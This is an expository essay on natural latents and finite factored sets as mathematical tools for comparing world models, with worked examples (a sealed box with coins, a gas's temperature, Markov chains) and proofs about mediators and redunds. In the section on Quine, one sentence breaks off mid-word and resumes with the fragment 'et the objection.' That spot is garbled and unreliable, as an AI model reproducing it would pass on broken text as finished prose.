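# Natural latents and finite factored sets: two mathematical tools for describing world models

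## Two models that predict the same things and describe the world differently

A world model is the representation that a person or a computer program uses to predict what it will observe. Much of it stands for things that nobody observes directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a die, and two models can agree on every prediction and still contain different things. Natural latents and finite factored sets are mathematical tools that address this difficulty. Natural latents, which John Wentworth and David Lorell developed, are hidden variables that every model in a broad class must be able to express. Finite factored sets, which the mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed, represent the set of possible worlds as a product of independent factors, from which one can work out which variables depend on each other and which come first.

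The online essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates this with two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who see the same series of numbers. Alice models the numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models them with a large neural network. Whenever they try to set up a bet, they find that they give roughly the same odds. Yet Alice's model contains a quantity for the die's bias, while Bob's contains many activations, none of them labeled as the bias.

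Suppose a sealed box reports two results, each heads or tails. Alice believes that the box holds two coins, one brass and one steel, and that it picks one at random and flips it twice. The brass coin lands heads 90% of the time and the steel coin 10%. Bob believes that the box has no coins. He thinks it generates the first result at random with equal chances and stores it in a memory cell, then produces the second result by repeating the stored value with probability 0.82 and otherwise reversing it. Alice puts the probability of two heads at ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41, and Bob puts it at ½ × 0.82 = 0.41. Both give 0.41 to two tails and 0.09 to each mixed outcome, so the results can't favor one model over the other. But the models have different hidden variables, the coin in Alice's and the memory cell in Bob's, and neither determines the other. If the cell holds heads, for example,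 the coin is brass with probability only 0.9.

### Quine's problem and the learning of words

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1975) raised the general problem in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*. One of his examples swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new text contradicts the old one and makes the same predictions, but Quine did not count it as a real rival, since anyone would call it the same theory in other words. He left open the more serious question of whether our whole system of the world has alternatives with the same observable consequences that no redefinition of terms can reconcile with it. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proves a version of the claim that such alternatives exist, for all consistent theories that postulate infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a computer could list.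 The proof concerns sets of sentences in formal logic, so it does not carry over directly to probabilistic models. In the box's small probabilistic example, no relabelling turns Alice's coin into Bob's cell, because the cell fixes the first result and the coin does not.

How much this should worry anyone is a matter of dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a case from physics that Bas van Fraassen made famous: Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moves at some constant velocity. It also sets out the reply of Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, who pointed out that the boundary of the observable shifts as instruments improve, so that two theories with equal predictions today may come apart tomorrow. (Alice and Bob could open the box.) They added that evidence can favour one of two such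 theories indirectly, for instance when only one of them follows from a wider theory with support of its own. Defenders of the problem answer that a fresh rival can take the place of each one that falls. For a reasoner who has to act on the evidence at hand, that answer seems to me-

et the objection.

But babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) observe in *Natural Latents*. They conclude that a child must rule out nearly all possible meanings before hearing the word. They cite no experiment for this, but a simple count supports the inference. Suppose a child can tell a thousand objects apart. A word could then stand for any of 2^1000 collections of them. A yes-or-no answer about one object at best halves the number of candidates, so ten answers leave at least 2^990. A child who reliably finds the right meaning after ten answers must therefore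 have started with at most about a thousand candidates.

Quine's point still holds despite this. Speakers who understand each other have evidently settled on similar variables, but this could be because human brains are alike or because of the environment. If the environment is the reason, a very different learner would find the same variables. Natural latents are relevant to this second possibility.

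### Models and their variables

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over what an agent observes and what it posits behind the observations. An observable, as used here, is a variable whose probabilities the agents being compared agree on. Observables are usually written X1, X2 and so on. The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into these variables, which is easy for two coin results but may be much harder for a photograph. They may disagree about everything else. A latent variable, or latent, is one that an agent does not observe directly but posits to explain the observables, such as Alice's coin or Bob's memory cell.

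A model's ontology is the set of variables it uses to describe the world. Alice and Bob make the same predictions but have different ontologies. Refining a model means replacing it with one that draws finer distinctions in its observables, its latents or its space of possible worlds. For example, Alice would refine her latent if she came to distinguish old brass coins from new ones. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) makes this idea exact by treating a variable as a partition, which sorts possible worlds into groups. One partition is finer than another if any two worlds grouped together in the first are also grouped together in the second. The value of the finer variable therefore determines the value of the coarser one.

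### Measuring uncertainty in bits

To say how nearly one variable fixes another, one needs a unit. The entropy of a variable X is the average surprise of its outcomes:

H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Alice's brass coin has only 0.469 bits, since its result is usually heads.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y after one learns X. Before any flip, Alice has 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin the box picked. After the first result she is 90% sure, whichever result it was, so 0.469 bits remain. After both results the average falls to about 0.26 bits. If H(Y|X) is zero, Y is a function of X, and if it is small, Y is nearly a function of X. In a larger example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (essentially, which side came up more often), and then flips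 it another 1,000 times. Her prior for the bias is uniform between 0 and 1. Given the second batch, the median of the first has a conditional entropy of 0.058 bits. This is small because the second batch leaves substantial doubt about that median only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of that range is about 6%, and within it roughly one bit of uncertainty about the median remains.

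The mutual information of two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between the first result and the choice of coin is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The mutual information between the two results is 0.32 bits, because someone who has seen the first result still has 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the second.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the cost of using a distribution Q when the true one is P:

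D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence is 0.531 bits per flip when a person mistakes the brass coin for a fair one and 0.737 bits when they mistake a fair coin for the brass one, so the order of the two distributions matters. Mutual information is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to the one that would hold if the two variables were independent.

### Graphs of dependence

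Two variables are conditionally independent given a third, Λ, if for every value of Λ

P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) P(x2 | λ)

In Alice's model the two results share 0.32 bits of information, but once she knows which coin the box picked, the first result gives her no further information about the second. A latent that makes the observables independent in this way is a mediator. Mediation is one of the two conditions a natural latent must meet. The other is redundancy, which means that one can work out the latent from each observable alone.

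A Bayes net displays such facts as a graph. Each variable is a node, arrows run from parents to children without forming a loop, and the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the graph X1 ← Λ → X2 this means

P(λ, x1, x2) = P(λ) P(x1 | λ) P(x2 | λ)

which is conditional independence in another notation. A distribution satisfies a graph if it factors in this way, even if it would also satisfy a graph with fewer arrows. If it factors only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell measure the error as the KL divergence from the true distribution to the product. A graph with no arrow between the two coin results, for instance, has an error of 0.32 bits.

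They also use the notation Y ← X → Y, with the same variable at both ends. If the fit is exact, Y is independent of its own copy given X. This is possible only if X leaves no uncertainty about Y, so X determines Y. In the approximate case, each term of the KL divergence reduces to log₂(1/P(y|x)), and the average of these is H(Y|X). The same unit therefore measures both how far variables are from being independent and how far one variable is from being a function of another.

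The rule for reading independence off a Bayes net is d-separation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Three nodes are enough to see how it works:

- In the fork X1 ← Λ → X2 and the chain X1 → Λ → X2, the outer variables may depend on each other, and knowing Λ blocks the path between them.
- In the collider X1 → Λ ← X2 the reverse holds. The outer variables are independent, and knowing Λ opens the path. If X1 and X2 are flips of two fair coins and Λ records whether they match, then neither flip is a clue to the other until one learns Λ, after which each flip fixes the other.

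In a larger graph, a set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. A path is blocked if it contains a known node that is not a collider on that path, or a collider that is unknown and has no known descendants. If two variables are d-separated, they are independent given the known ones in every distribution that satisfies the graph.

None of this settles the dispute over the box, because Bob's model satisfies the same fork as Alice's, with his memory cell as the middle variable. The cell is an exact copy of the first result, so the two results are independent given the cell.

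### Two questions and their origins

Natural latents help identify which variables any adequate model must be able to express. A model is adequate in this sense if it gives the right probabilities for the observables and its latents account for all the dependence between them. Finite factored sets treat possible worlds as built up from independent choices, and help identify which variables depend on each other and which come before which. Predictions alone don't settle this either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground has three possible explanations. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both.

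Pearl's methods can often recover the direction of the arrows when there are more variables to compare. Garrabrant, who published his theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that these methods take a list of variables as given. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason from the wrong list. One could instead start from a set of outcomes and include every variable that can be defined on it, but many of these variables are functions of one another. Two coin flips have four possible outcomes, which can be sorted into groups in fifteen ways (including putting all four in one group), each of which defines a variable. Three of these variables are the first result, the second result and whether the two match, and any two of them determine the third. Pearl's early methods lack tools for inferring order among variables related in this way, unless one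 also has data from interventions.

In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a conversation with Daniel Filan, Garrabrant traced his interest to decision theory. An agent acts on a rough picture of what will happen, and its action then affects what happens, so a diagram that treats the picture and the event as one variable contains a loop. He hoped to remove such loops by treating the rough picture and the detailed event as separate variables. He also described himself as a sceptic about variables who believes that nothing about them is real beyond the information they carry.

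Wentworth started from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out to test in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). It holds that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural", meaning that a wide range of learners would arrive at roughly the same ones. The slides of Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* give his account of an abstraction as a summary of whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant far away. For a gas, a few numbers such as pressure and temperature replace the positions of all its molecules. Natural latents, which he and Lorell introduced in 2023, turn this idea into conditions on a probability distribution, with explicit allowances for error. It is less clear how common natural latents are. A reader's review of their 2023 post, *Natural Latents*, lists as an open question which properties of environments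 and agents would produce many of them.

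## What a natural latent is and when one exists

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund (a latent that meets the redundancy condition). Either condition is trivial to meet by itself. A constant is a redund over any observables, because its value is known without looking at any of them. X1 is always a mediator between X1 and X2, because someone who knows X1 can't learn more about it from X2. It is harder to find a latent that contains everything the observables share and nothing else.

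### The deterministic definition

For two observables, mediation is the conditional independence of X1 and X2 given Λ. For redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell require functions f1 and f2 such that, with probability 1,

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

This is the deterministic definition, because each observable fixes the latent's value. Real cases rarely meet either condition exactly, so each condition has an error, measured in bits. The mediation error is I(X1;X2|Λ), the information the observables still share, on average, once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only X1 or only X2. A latent is natural to within ε if neither error exceeds ε.

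*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a 2024 post on this version, leaves open whether a small H(Λ|X1) means that some function of X1 equals Λ with high probability. It does, because a standard inequality shows that guessing the most probable value of Λ given X1 is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. In the example of Carol's coin, the conditional entropy is 0.058 bits, so the second batch of flips gives the wrong median for the first at most 2.9% of the time.

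The box with two results shows how a latent can meet one condition and fail the other:

| Latent | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | H(Λ\|X1) | H(Λ\|X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's coin | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Bob's memory cell | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

The constant has the smallest maximum error, 0.32 bits, but that is all the information the two results share, so the constant explains none of it. An error is therefore hard to judge without comparing it with the mutual information of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell give two flips of a coin of unknown bias as a case with no good natural latent. If every bias is equally likely, a constant has an error of only 0.08 bits, but that is again all the information the flips share.

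### The stochastic definition

In their 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell used a looser definition that allows the latent to stay uncertain. It has three conditions:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0
I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0
I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0

The second condition means that someone who knows X1 learns nothing more about the latent from X2, even if they still don't know its value. Each of the three variables mediates between the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out that this makes stochastic natural latents fairly easy to look for in data, since one can search for triples of variables with this property.

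Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one. If X1 determines Λ, then X2 gives no further information about Λ, and in the approximate case I(Λ;X2|X1) is at most H(Λ|X1). The converse fails because a stochastic natural latent may contain noise. For example, if L is a deterministic natural latent and N is a fair coin flip independent of L and both observables, then the pair (L, N) is a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one.

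- The pair is a mediator. Since N has no bearing on the observables, P(x1, x2 | l, n) equals P(x1, x2 | l), which factors.
- It meets the stochastic redundancy conditions. X1 fixes L and leaves only N uncertain, and X2 gives no information about N. The same holds with X1 and X2 exchanged.
- It isn't a deterministic natural latent, because H(L, N | X1) is 1 bit.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a latent combines the bias of a coin with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. The stochastic definition therefore determines what information a latent carries about the observables, but not what else it contains. It is much harder to determine whether every approximate stochastic natural latent has a deterministic counterpart with similar errors.

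The 2023 and 2025 definitions differ when there are more than two observables. The 2025 definition requires each observable alone to determine the latent, while the 2023 definition requires only that any one observable can be ignored without losing information about the latent. With two observables these conditions are equivalent, since ignoring one leaves the other. With 1,000 rolls of a die, the die's bias approximately meets the 2023 condition but not the 2025 one, because any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, while a single roll gives very little information about it. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds also get worse as the number of observables grows. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the second 500 as another.

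The latent is the bias, not the average frequencies of the 1,000 rolls. Someone who knows the exact frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the last one by subtraction. The frequencies therefore fail both conditions, although they differ from the bias only in their last few digits. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this kind of detail.

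### When an exact natural latent exists

According to Wentworth and Lorell, two observables X1 and X2 have an exact natural latent if and only if they are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. A deterministic constraint is a pair of functions f1 and f2 for which f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. The following proof assumes that the variables have finitely many values.

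Suppose first that such a constraint exists, and call the common value of the two functions G. Each observable determines G, so G is a redund. The observables are independent given G, so G is also a mediator and therefore a natural latent.

Now suppose that a natural latent Λ exists. If it is deterministic, then Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) is itself the constraint, and mediation gives the independence. If it is stochastic, Wentworth and Lorell let f1(x1) stand for the whole probability distribution of Λ given X1 = x1, and f2(x2) for its distribution given X2 = x2. For every pair of values that can occur together, the redundancy conditions give

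P(λ | x1) = P(λ | x1, x2) = P(λ | x2)

so f1(x1) = f2(x2), and this is a deterministic constraint. Call the common value G again. They state without proof that G is a natural latent, which takes two steps to show:

1. G is the distribution of Λ given the observables. Once someone knows G, the observables give no further information about Λ, and Λ gives none about them. So P(x1, x2 | g) = P(x1, x2 | g, λ) for any λ that is possible under g.
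2. Given λ, the observables are independent, by mediation. Learning that G = g as well only restricts X1 to one set of values and X2 to another. Two independent variables stay independent when each is restricted in this way, so P(x1, x2 | g, λ) factors, and P(x1, x2 | g) does too.

In a table of joint probabilities, the criterion has a simple appearance. One can reorder the rows and columns so that all the probability lies in separate blocks, and within each block every entry is the product of a row factor and a column factor. The latent is the label of the block. Here is an example with four values for each observable:

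| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X1 = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Let Λ be "low" if the values are 1 or 2 and "high" if they are 3 or 4. Either observable alone determines Λ. Given "low", each of the four possible pairs has probability 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2, so the observables are independent. The same is true given "high". The two labels are equally likely, so Λ has an entropy of 1 bit. Each observable has an entropy of 2 bits and the pair has 3, so their mutual information is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, all of which Λ accounts for.

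The label can fail to be an exact natural latent in two ways. If the pairs (1,1) and (2,2) have probability 3/16 and the pairs (1,2) and (2,1) have probability 1/16, each observable still reveals the label, but the two are no longer independent given "low", so the mediation error is 0.09 bits. Alternatively, suppose that 1% of the time a fault replaces X2 with a random number from 1 to 4. If we define the label by X1, it remains an exact mediator, but X2 indicates the wrong block with probability 0.005, so the redundancy error is 0.045 bits.

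After this fault, no exact natural latent exists. Every cell of the table has a positive probability, so the whole table is a single block, and an exact natural latent would require the observables to be independent, which they are not. Wentworth and Lorell noted in 2023 that whenever no combination of values has probability zero, only independent observables have an exact natural latent, and that latent carries no information about them. Since measurements nearly always contain noise, almost every natural latent of practical interest is approximate.

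### Two older measures of what variables share

In the 1970s, information theorists gave two different answers to the question of how much two variables have in common. The 2026 post *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* connects both to natural latents.

The common information of Gács and Körner (1973), K, is the entropy of the largest redund, meaning the highest-entropy variable that can be computed with certainty from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. One can find this variable by drawing a line between each value of X1 and each value of X2 that can occur with it. A redund must take the same value at both ends of a line, so the largest one is the label of the connected piece. The table above has two pieces, and K is 1 bit.

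A mediator Λ must explain all the dependence between the observables X1 and X2. Wyner's (1975) common information, C, is the least information any mediator can carry about them, measured by I(Λ;X1,X2).

The mutual information always lies between the two:

K ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C

The first inequality holds because the largest redund, V, is a function of X1 and also of X2, so the observables share at least H(V) bits. The second holds because all the information that X1 gives about X2 passes through the mediator, so the mediator must carry at least that much.

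If an exact natural latent exists, all three quantities are equal. Its block label G is a redund, so H(G) is at most K, and a mediator, so C is at most H(G). C is therefore at most K, and since the mutual information always lies between K and C, the three must be equal. The converse also holds. The mutual information equals K plus the observables' conditional mutual information given V. If K equals the mutual information, the conditional term is zero, so V is a mediator and therefore a natural latent.

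The three can differ a lot, for example when X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of X that is wrong with probability 0.1.

- K is 0. All four combinations can occur, so there is only one connected piece.
- The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, where 0.469 is the entropy of a 10% error.
- C is 0.873 bits. The cheapest mediator is a hidden fair bit of which X and Y are both noisy copies, each wrong with probability a. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so 2a(1 − a) = 0.1 and a = 0.0528. The entropy of an error with that probability is 0.298 bits. The pair (X, Y) has 1.469 bits of entropy, of which 2 × 0.298 remain once the hidden bit is known, and the difference is 0.873.

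So no exact natural latent exists for the noisy copy. K is also far more sensitive to small faults than the mutual information is. The 1% fault in the four-by-four table lowers K from 1 bit to 0, while the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits.

Alice's coin is a mediator of Wyner's kind. The two results in the box disagree 18% of the time, as they would if each copied a hidden bit with an independent 10% chance of error (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18). No mediator carries less information about the results than this bit, which carries 0.74 bits, whereas Bob's memory cell carries a full bit. By this measure, Alice's model is more compact, although her coin isn't a natural latent either.

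Neither measure counts information that the observables provide only together. For example, whether a combination lock opens depends on all of its dials. If the dials are set at random, one dial gives almost no information about whether the lock opens, so that fact is neither a redund nor any part of the information the dials share. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) proves a related limit for schemes that divide the information two variables give about a third into redundant, unique and joint parts. If the two variables are independent, any measure of redundancy based on common information can make some of the parts negative.

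### How small the errors can be

Since exact natural latents are so rare, it's worth knowing how close an approximate one can get. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a 2026 post, derives an identity for the errors in the stochastic definition:

I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

The left side adds up the two redundancy errors, and the last term on the right is the mediation error. The identity follows from the chain rule for mutual information and holds for any distribution. For an exact mediator the last term is zero, so the redundancy errors add up to at least C minus the mutual information. For the noisy copy, this lower bound is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits for each observable if the two errors are equal.

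The post also works out the case of two observables with a joint normal distribution and correlation ρ. The exact mediator with the smallest total redundancy error has an error of ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits with respect to each observable. Oddly, this error grows as the observables become more alike, approaching half a bit as ρ approaches 1, but it drops to zero when they are identical. For nearly identical observables, allowing some mediation error can reduce the largest of the mediation and redundancy errors to about 0.21 bits, but no further.

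The half bit also appears in the standard example of a die's bias. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll the same two-outcome die many times, and equally often. The bias is an exact mediator between their results. But adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data, which halves the variance of her estimate and so gives her half a bit more information about the bias. This gain does not shrink as the runs get longer, so more data makes her estimate more precise without making the exact bias any more redundant.

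#### The temperature of a gas

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is an ideal gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. The observables are the low-level states (the positions and velocities of all the molecules) of two small regions some distance apart. The latent is the temperature. Their 2023 version adds the pressure, which also varies if the container can change size. Each region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, which supports redundancy. The chaotic motion of the molecules removes other connections between distant regions, so their states should be almost independent given the temperature, which supports mediation.

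Wentworth and Lorell argue for mediation informally. They don't calculate how much information two regions share beyond the temperature, and regions that touch certainly share some, since molecules cross between them. Redundancy is easier to estimate. A cubic millimetre of argon at room temperature and pressure contains about 2.5 × 10^16 atoms, and their velocities determine the temperature to within about 1.5 millionths of a degree. If someone initially knew the temperature only to within a 10-degree range, two such regions would share about 20 bits of information about it.

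As with the die, the second region halves the variance of the estimate from the first, so the exact temperature has a redundancy error of half a bit under the stochastic definition. The error is much larger under the deterministic definition, because no region determines every digit. If we round the temperature to a thousandth of a degree, the two regions almost always agree, and the redundancy error is only about 0.004 bits. But the regions still share information about the dropped digits, so the mediation error rises to about 7 bits. The temperature is a good natural latent in the sense that half a bit is small compared with 20. Neither a larger region nor a better choice of rounding brings both errors close to zero.

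#### The conserved part of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which each state depends only on the one before it. Wentworth and Lorell consider chains whose state has one part that almost certainly stays the same over T steps and another part that, after T steps, no longer depends on where it started. The observables are the first state and the state T steps later, and the conserved part should be an approximate natural latent between them.

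For instance, suppose a particle starts in one of two rooms, in either the left or the right half. The two rooms are equally likely, and so are the two halves. At each step the particle switches halves with probability 0.1 and, independently, switches rooms with probability 1 in 100,000. Let the latent be the starting room. The mediation error is then the information about the half that the starting and later states still share, and the redundancy error is how uncertain the starting room remains to someone who sees only the later state.

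| Steps between the observables | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.99 |

After one step, the particle is probably still in the same half of the room, so the room alone doesn't explain what the states share. After 100,000 steps, it has probably changed rooms at least once, and the later state gives almost no information about the first room. After 20 steps, both errors are tiny. Unlike temperature, the room has only two values, so there are no further digits for the observables to share. Both approximations depend on the particle moving around within a room much faster than it changes rooms. The same latent can be natural for one pair of observables and useless for another pair from the same process.

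### When two agents almost agree

These definitions concern a single probability distribution over the observables, but two agents who learn from different data will rarely have exactly the same distribution. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that if two distributions are close in KL divergence, their natural latents carry nearly the same information. Their *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample.

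The example concerns a channel that takes in a million random bits, X1, and outputs a million bits, X2. Either the channel works perfectly and X2 equals X1, or it is broken and X2 is random and independent of X1. The first agent is almost certain that the channel works and assigns a probability of 2^−50, about one in 10^15, to its being broken. The second agent has these probabilities reversed. An update of about 50 bits would turn either agent's view into the other's, so the KL divergence between them is about 50 bits in each direction.

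For the first agent, X1 is a natural latent. It is an exact mediator, and X2 also reveals it unless the channel is broken, so its redundancy error is 2^−50 times a million bits, or less than a billionth of a bit. For the second agent, a constant is a natural latent with an error of about the same size. X1 carries a million bits about the observables, while the constant carries none. In general, if the channel carries N bits and the less likely hypothesis has probability 2^−M, the errors are about N/2^M and the divergence is about M bits, but the latents differ by N bits. Since N can grow almost as fast as 2^M, no bound of the kind they wanted is possible.

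Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that natural latents translate between models holds when mediation and redundancy are only approximate, but not when the agents only approximately agree about the observables, as they acknowledged in 2025. The two agents in the counterexample expect opposite things from the channel, and Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that the distributions are intuitively very different, so it doesn't show that small differences in experience lead to different concepts. The construction also needs 2^M to be much larger than N, which for a million bits means a divergence well above 20 bits, so it leaves open what happens when agents differ by a small fraction of a bit.

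One reader of the post doubted that the sensitivity is a fault, because a short paper with a decisive experiment can make scientists abandon one theory of the brain for another, and their concepts ought to change when it does. This is a fair point about learning from evidence, but it doesn't help two agents who want to know whether their words mean the same thing before either has seen the paper.

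Wentworth and Lorell suggest choosing the latent more carefully. An agent can draw a new value of each observable from its distribution given the others, and use the set of new values as the latent. This is called resampling. In the channel example, the two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the observables. But for any given value of the latent, the agents' predictions for the observables differ by only about 100 bits on average. A month later, Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound for this construction, which they describe as mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

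*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a follow-up post from August 2024, instead considers a weighted mixture of several models, such as a bank's different models of share prices. If a latent such as "market conditions" stays approximately natural whatever the weights, then it is approximately natural in each model. A single model that returns random prices regardless of market conditions is enough to violate this requirement. No latent can meet it in the channel example, because a working channel needs a latent that carries the million bits, while a broken channel allows only a latent that carries no information.

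## Why natural latents translate between models

Suppose Alice wants to describe the world with a latent that she can count on finding in Bob's model, although she has never seen his model. Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions about the two agents:

- They give the same joint distribution to two observables, X1 and X2.
- They divide what they observe into X1 and X2 in the same way.
- Each agent's latent is a mediator, so it explains all the dependence between X1 and X2 in that agent's own model.

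An agent's latent can be a single variable or a large collection of variables, such as all the activations in Bob's neural network. Alice's latent translates into Bob's model if the value of his latent determines the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee this for every latent Bob might have if and only if her latent is a deterministic natural latent.

### A mediator determines every redund

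Let M be any mediator and R any redund, with R = f1(X1) = f2(X2). The first theorem is that R must be a function of M. Intuitively, X1 and X2 can share information only through M, and both contain R, so M must contain it too.

For the proof, fix a value m of M, and assume that R has finitely many values.

1. Given m, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are also independent.
2. Let p be the probability, given m, that f1(X1) has some value v. Since f2(X2) always equals f1(X1), it has the value v with the same probability.
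3. The probability that both equal v is p, because they are always equal. It is also p × p, because they are independent. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1.

Given m, then, R has only one possible value, and R is a function of M.

M can come from Bob's model and R from Alice's, because R is a function of X1, and anyone who has a distribution over X1 can add R to it. Bob's model therefore determines how R relates to M, even if Bob has never thought about R.

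### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so it can take either role in the theorem. Three corollaries follow:

- **It is the smallest mediator.** Because it is a redund, every other mediator determines it and so contains at least as much information.
- **It is the largest redund.** Because it is a mediator, it determines every other redund.
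- **It is unique up to relabelling.** If two latents are both natural, each is a function of the other.

In the four-by-four table above, for example, X1 is also a mediator, and it determines the natural latent, which is the label "low" or "high".

The theorem is also consistent with the sealed box, where Alice's coin and Bob's memory cell don't determine each other. Both are mediators, but neither is a redund, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that either determines the other.

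### Why only natural latents carry the guarantee

For the converse, suppose that Alice's latent is a mediator and that every latent Bob could choose determines it. Bob could choose X1, since X1 is always a mediator between X1 and X2, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1. He could instead choose X2, so her latent must also be a function of X2. Her latent is therefore a redund as well as a mediator, which makes it natural.

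The assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator is necessary. Every latent determines a constant, so a constant always translates, but it accounts for nothing the observables share. The latents that translate into every mediator are exactly the redunds. The natural latent is the only redund, up to relabelling, that also accounts for everything the observables share.

The converse also depends on how freely Bob can choose his latent. Few people would explain two coin results by a hidden variable that copies the first. If Bob had to use the mediator that carries the least information about the observables, he could end up choosing Alice's coin, and her latent would translate without being natural. Wentworth and Lorell therefore limit their claim that these conditions are the most general to cases without further constraints.

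Under the stochastic definition, Alice can guarantee less. According to the 2024 post *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, her latent is a function of Bob's latent and some noise independent of everything else. For example, if her latent includes the rainfall in Honolulu, Bob's latent may contain nothing about it, in which case he could only fill in that part with a random number.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

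If the conditions hold only approximately, the mediator nearly determines the redund:

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The other two are the uncertainties about R that remain given each observable alone. Wentworth and Lorell state the bound as the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, where the redundancy error is the larger of these two uncertainties.

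The proof starts with the graph X1 ← M → X2. Attaching a copy of R to each observable gives R ← X1 ← M → X2 → R. Each copy increases the error by at most the uncertainty about R given that observable. Dropping X1 and X2 can't increase the error, and it leaves R ← M → R, whose error is H(R|M).

The same bound follows from two steps with entropies:

1. Split the uncertainty about R given M into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain: H(R|M) = I(R;X1|M) + H(R|M,X1). The remaining part is at most H(R|X1).
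2. The part that X1 would remove is at most I(X1;X2|M) + I(R;X1|M,X2), by the chain rule for mutual information. The last of these terms is at most H(R|X2).

The corollaries also hold approximately. If two latents are both natural to within ε, each leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other.

In the box, Alice's coin has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits for each result, so the bound says that at most 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the coin remain once Bob's memory cell is known. This is a weak bound, because the choice of coin has an entropy of only 1 bit. The actual remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits.

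#### Carol's coin

The bound is more useful for Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, where the bias is an exact mediator. Let R be the median of the first batch. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R. Wentworth and Lorell calculated this figure with a short script that covers every possible pair of head counts.

Their bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median once the bias is known. As they point out in an exercise, keeping the two errors separate lowers this to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, smaller than 0.058 by a factor of about √2, because the second batch is itself only a noisy measurement of the bias.

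The same bound holds for any other exact mediator between the batches. If Bob explains the flips with a complicated physical model of the coin, and the batches are independent given his latent, that latent also leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median.

The bias nearly determines the median, but the median isn't a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, mostly about the exact size of the bias, and the median accounts for less than one of those bits.

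### Why it helps to group the observables

The errors can become much larger with many observables, so Wentworth and Lorell prefer to divide the 1,000 die rolls into two halves.

One reason is that the mediation error for n observables is the sum of the information that each one still shares with all the earlier ones once the latent is known. If each new roll shared only 0.001 bits with the earlier rolls, the total for 1,000 rolls would be about 1 bit. When the rolls are grouped into two halves, the sum includes only the dependence between the halves.

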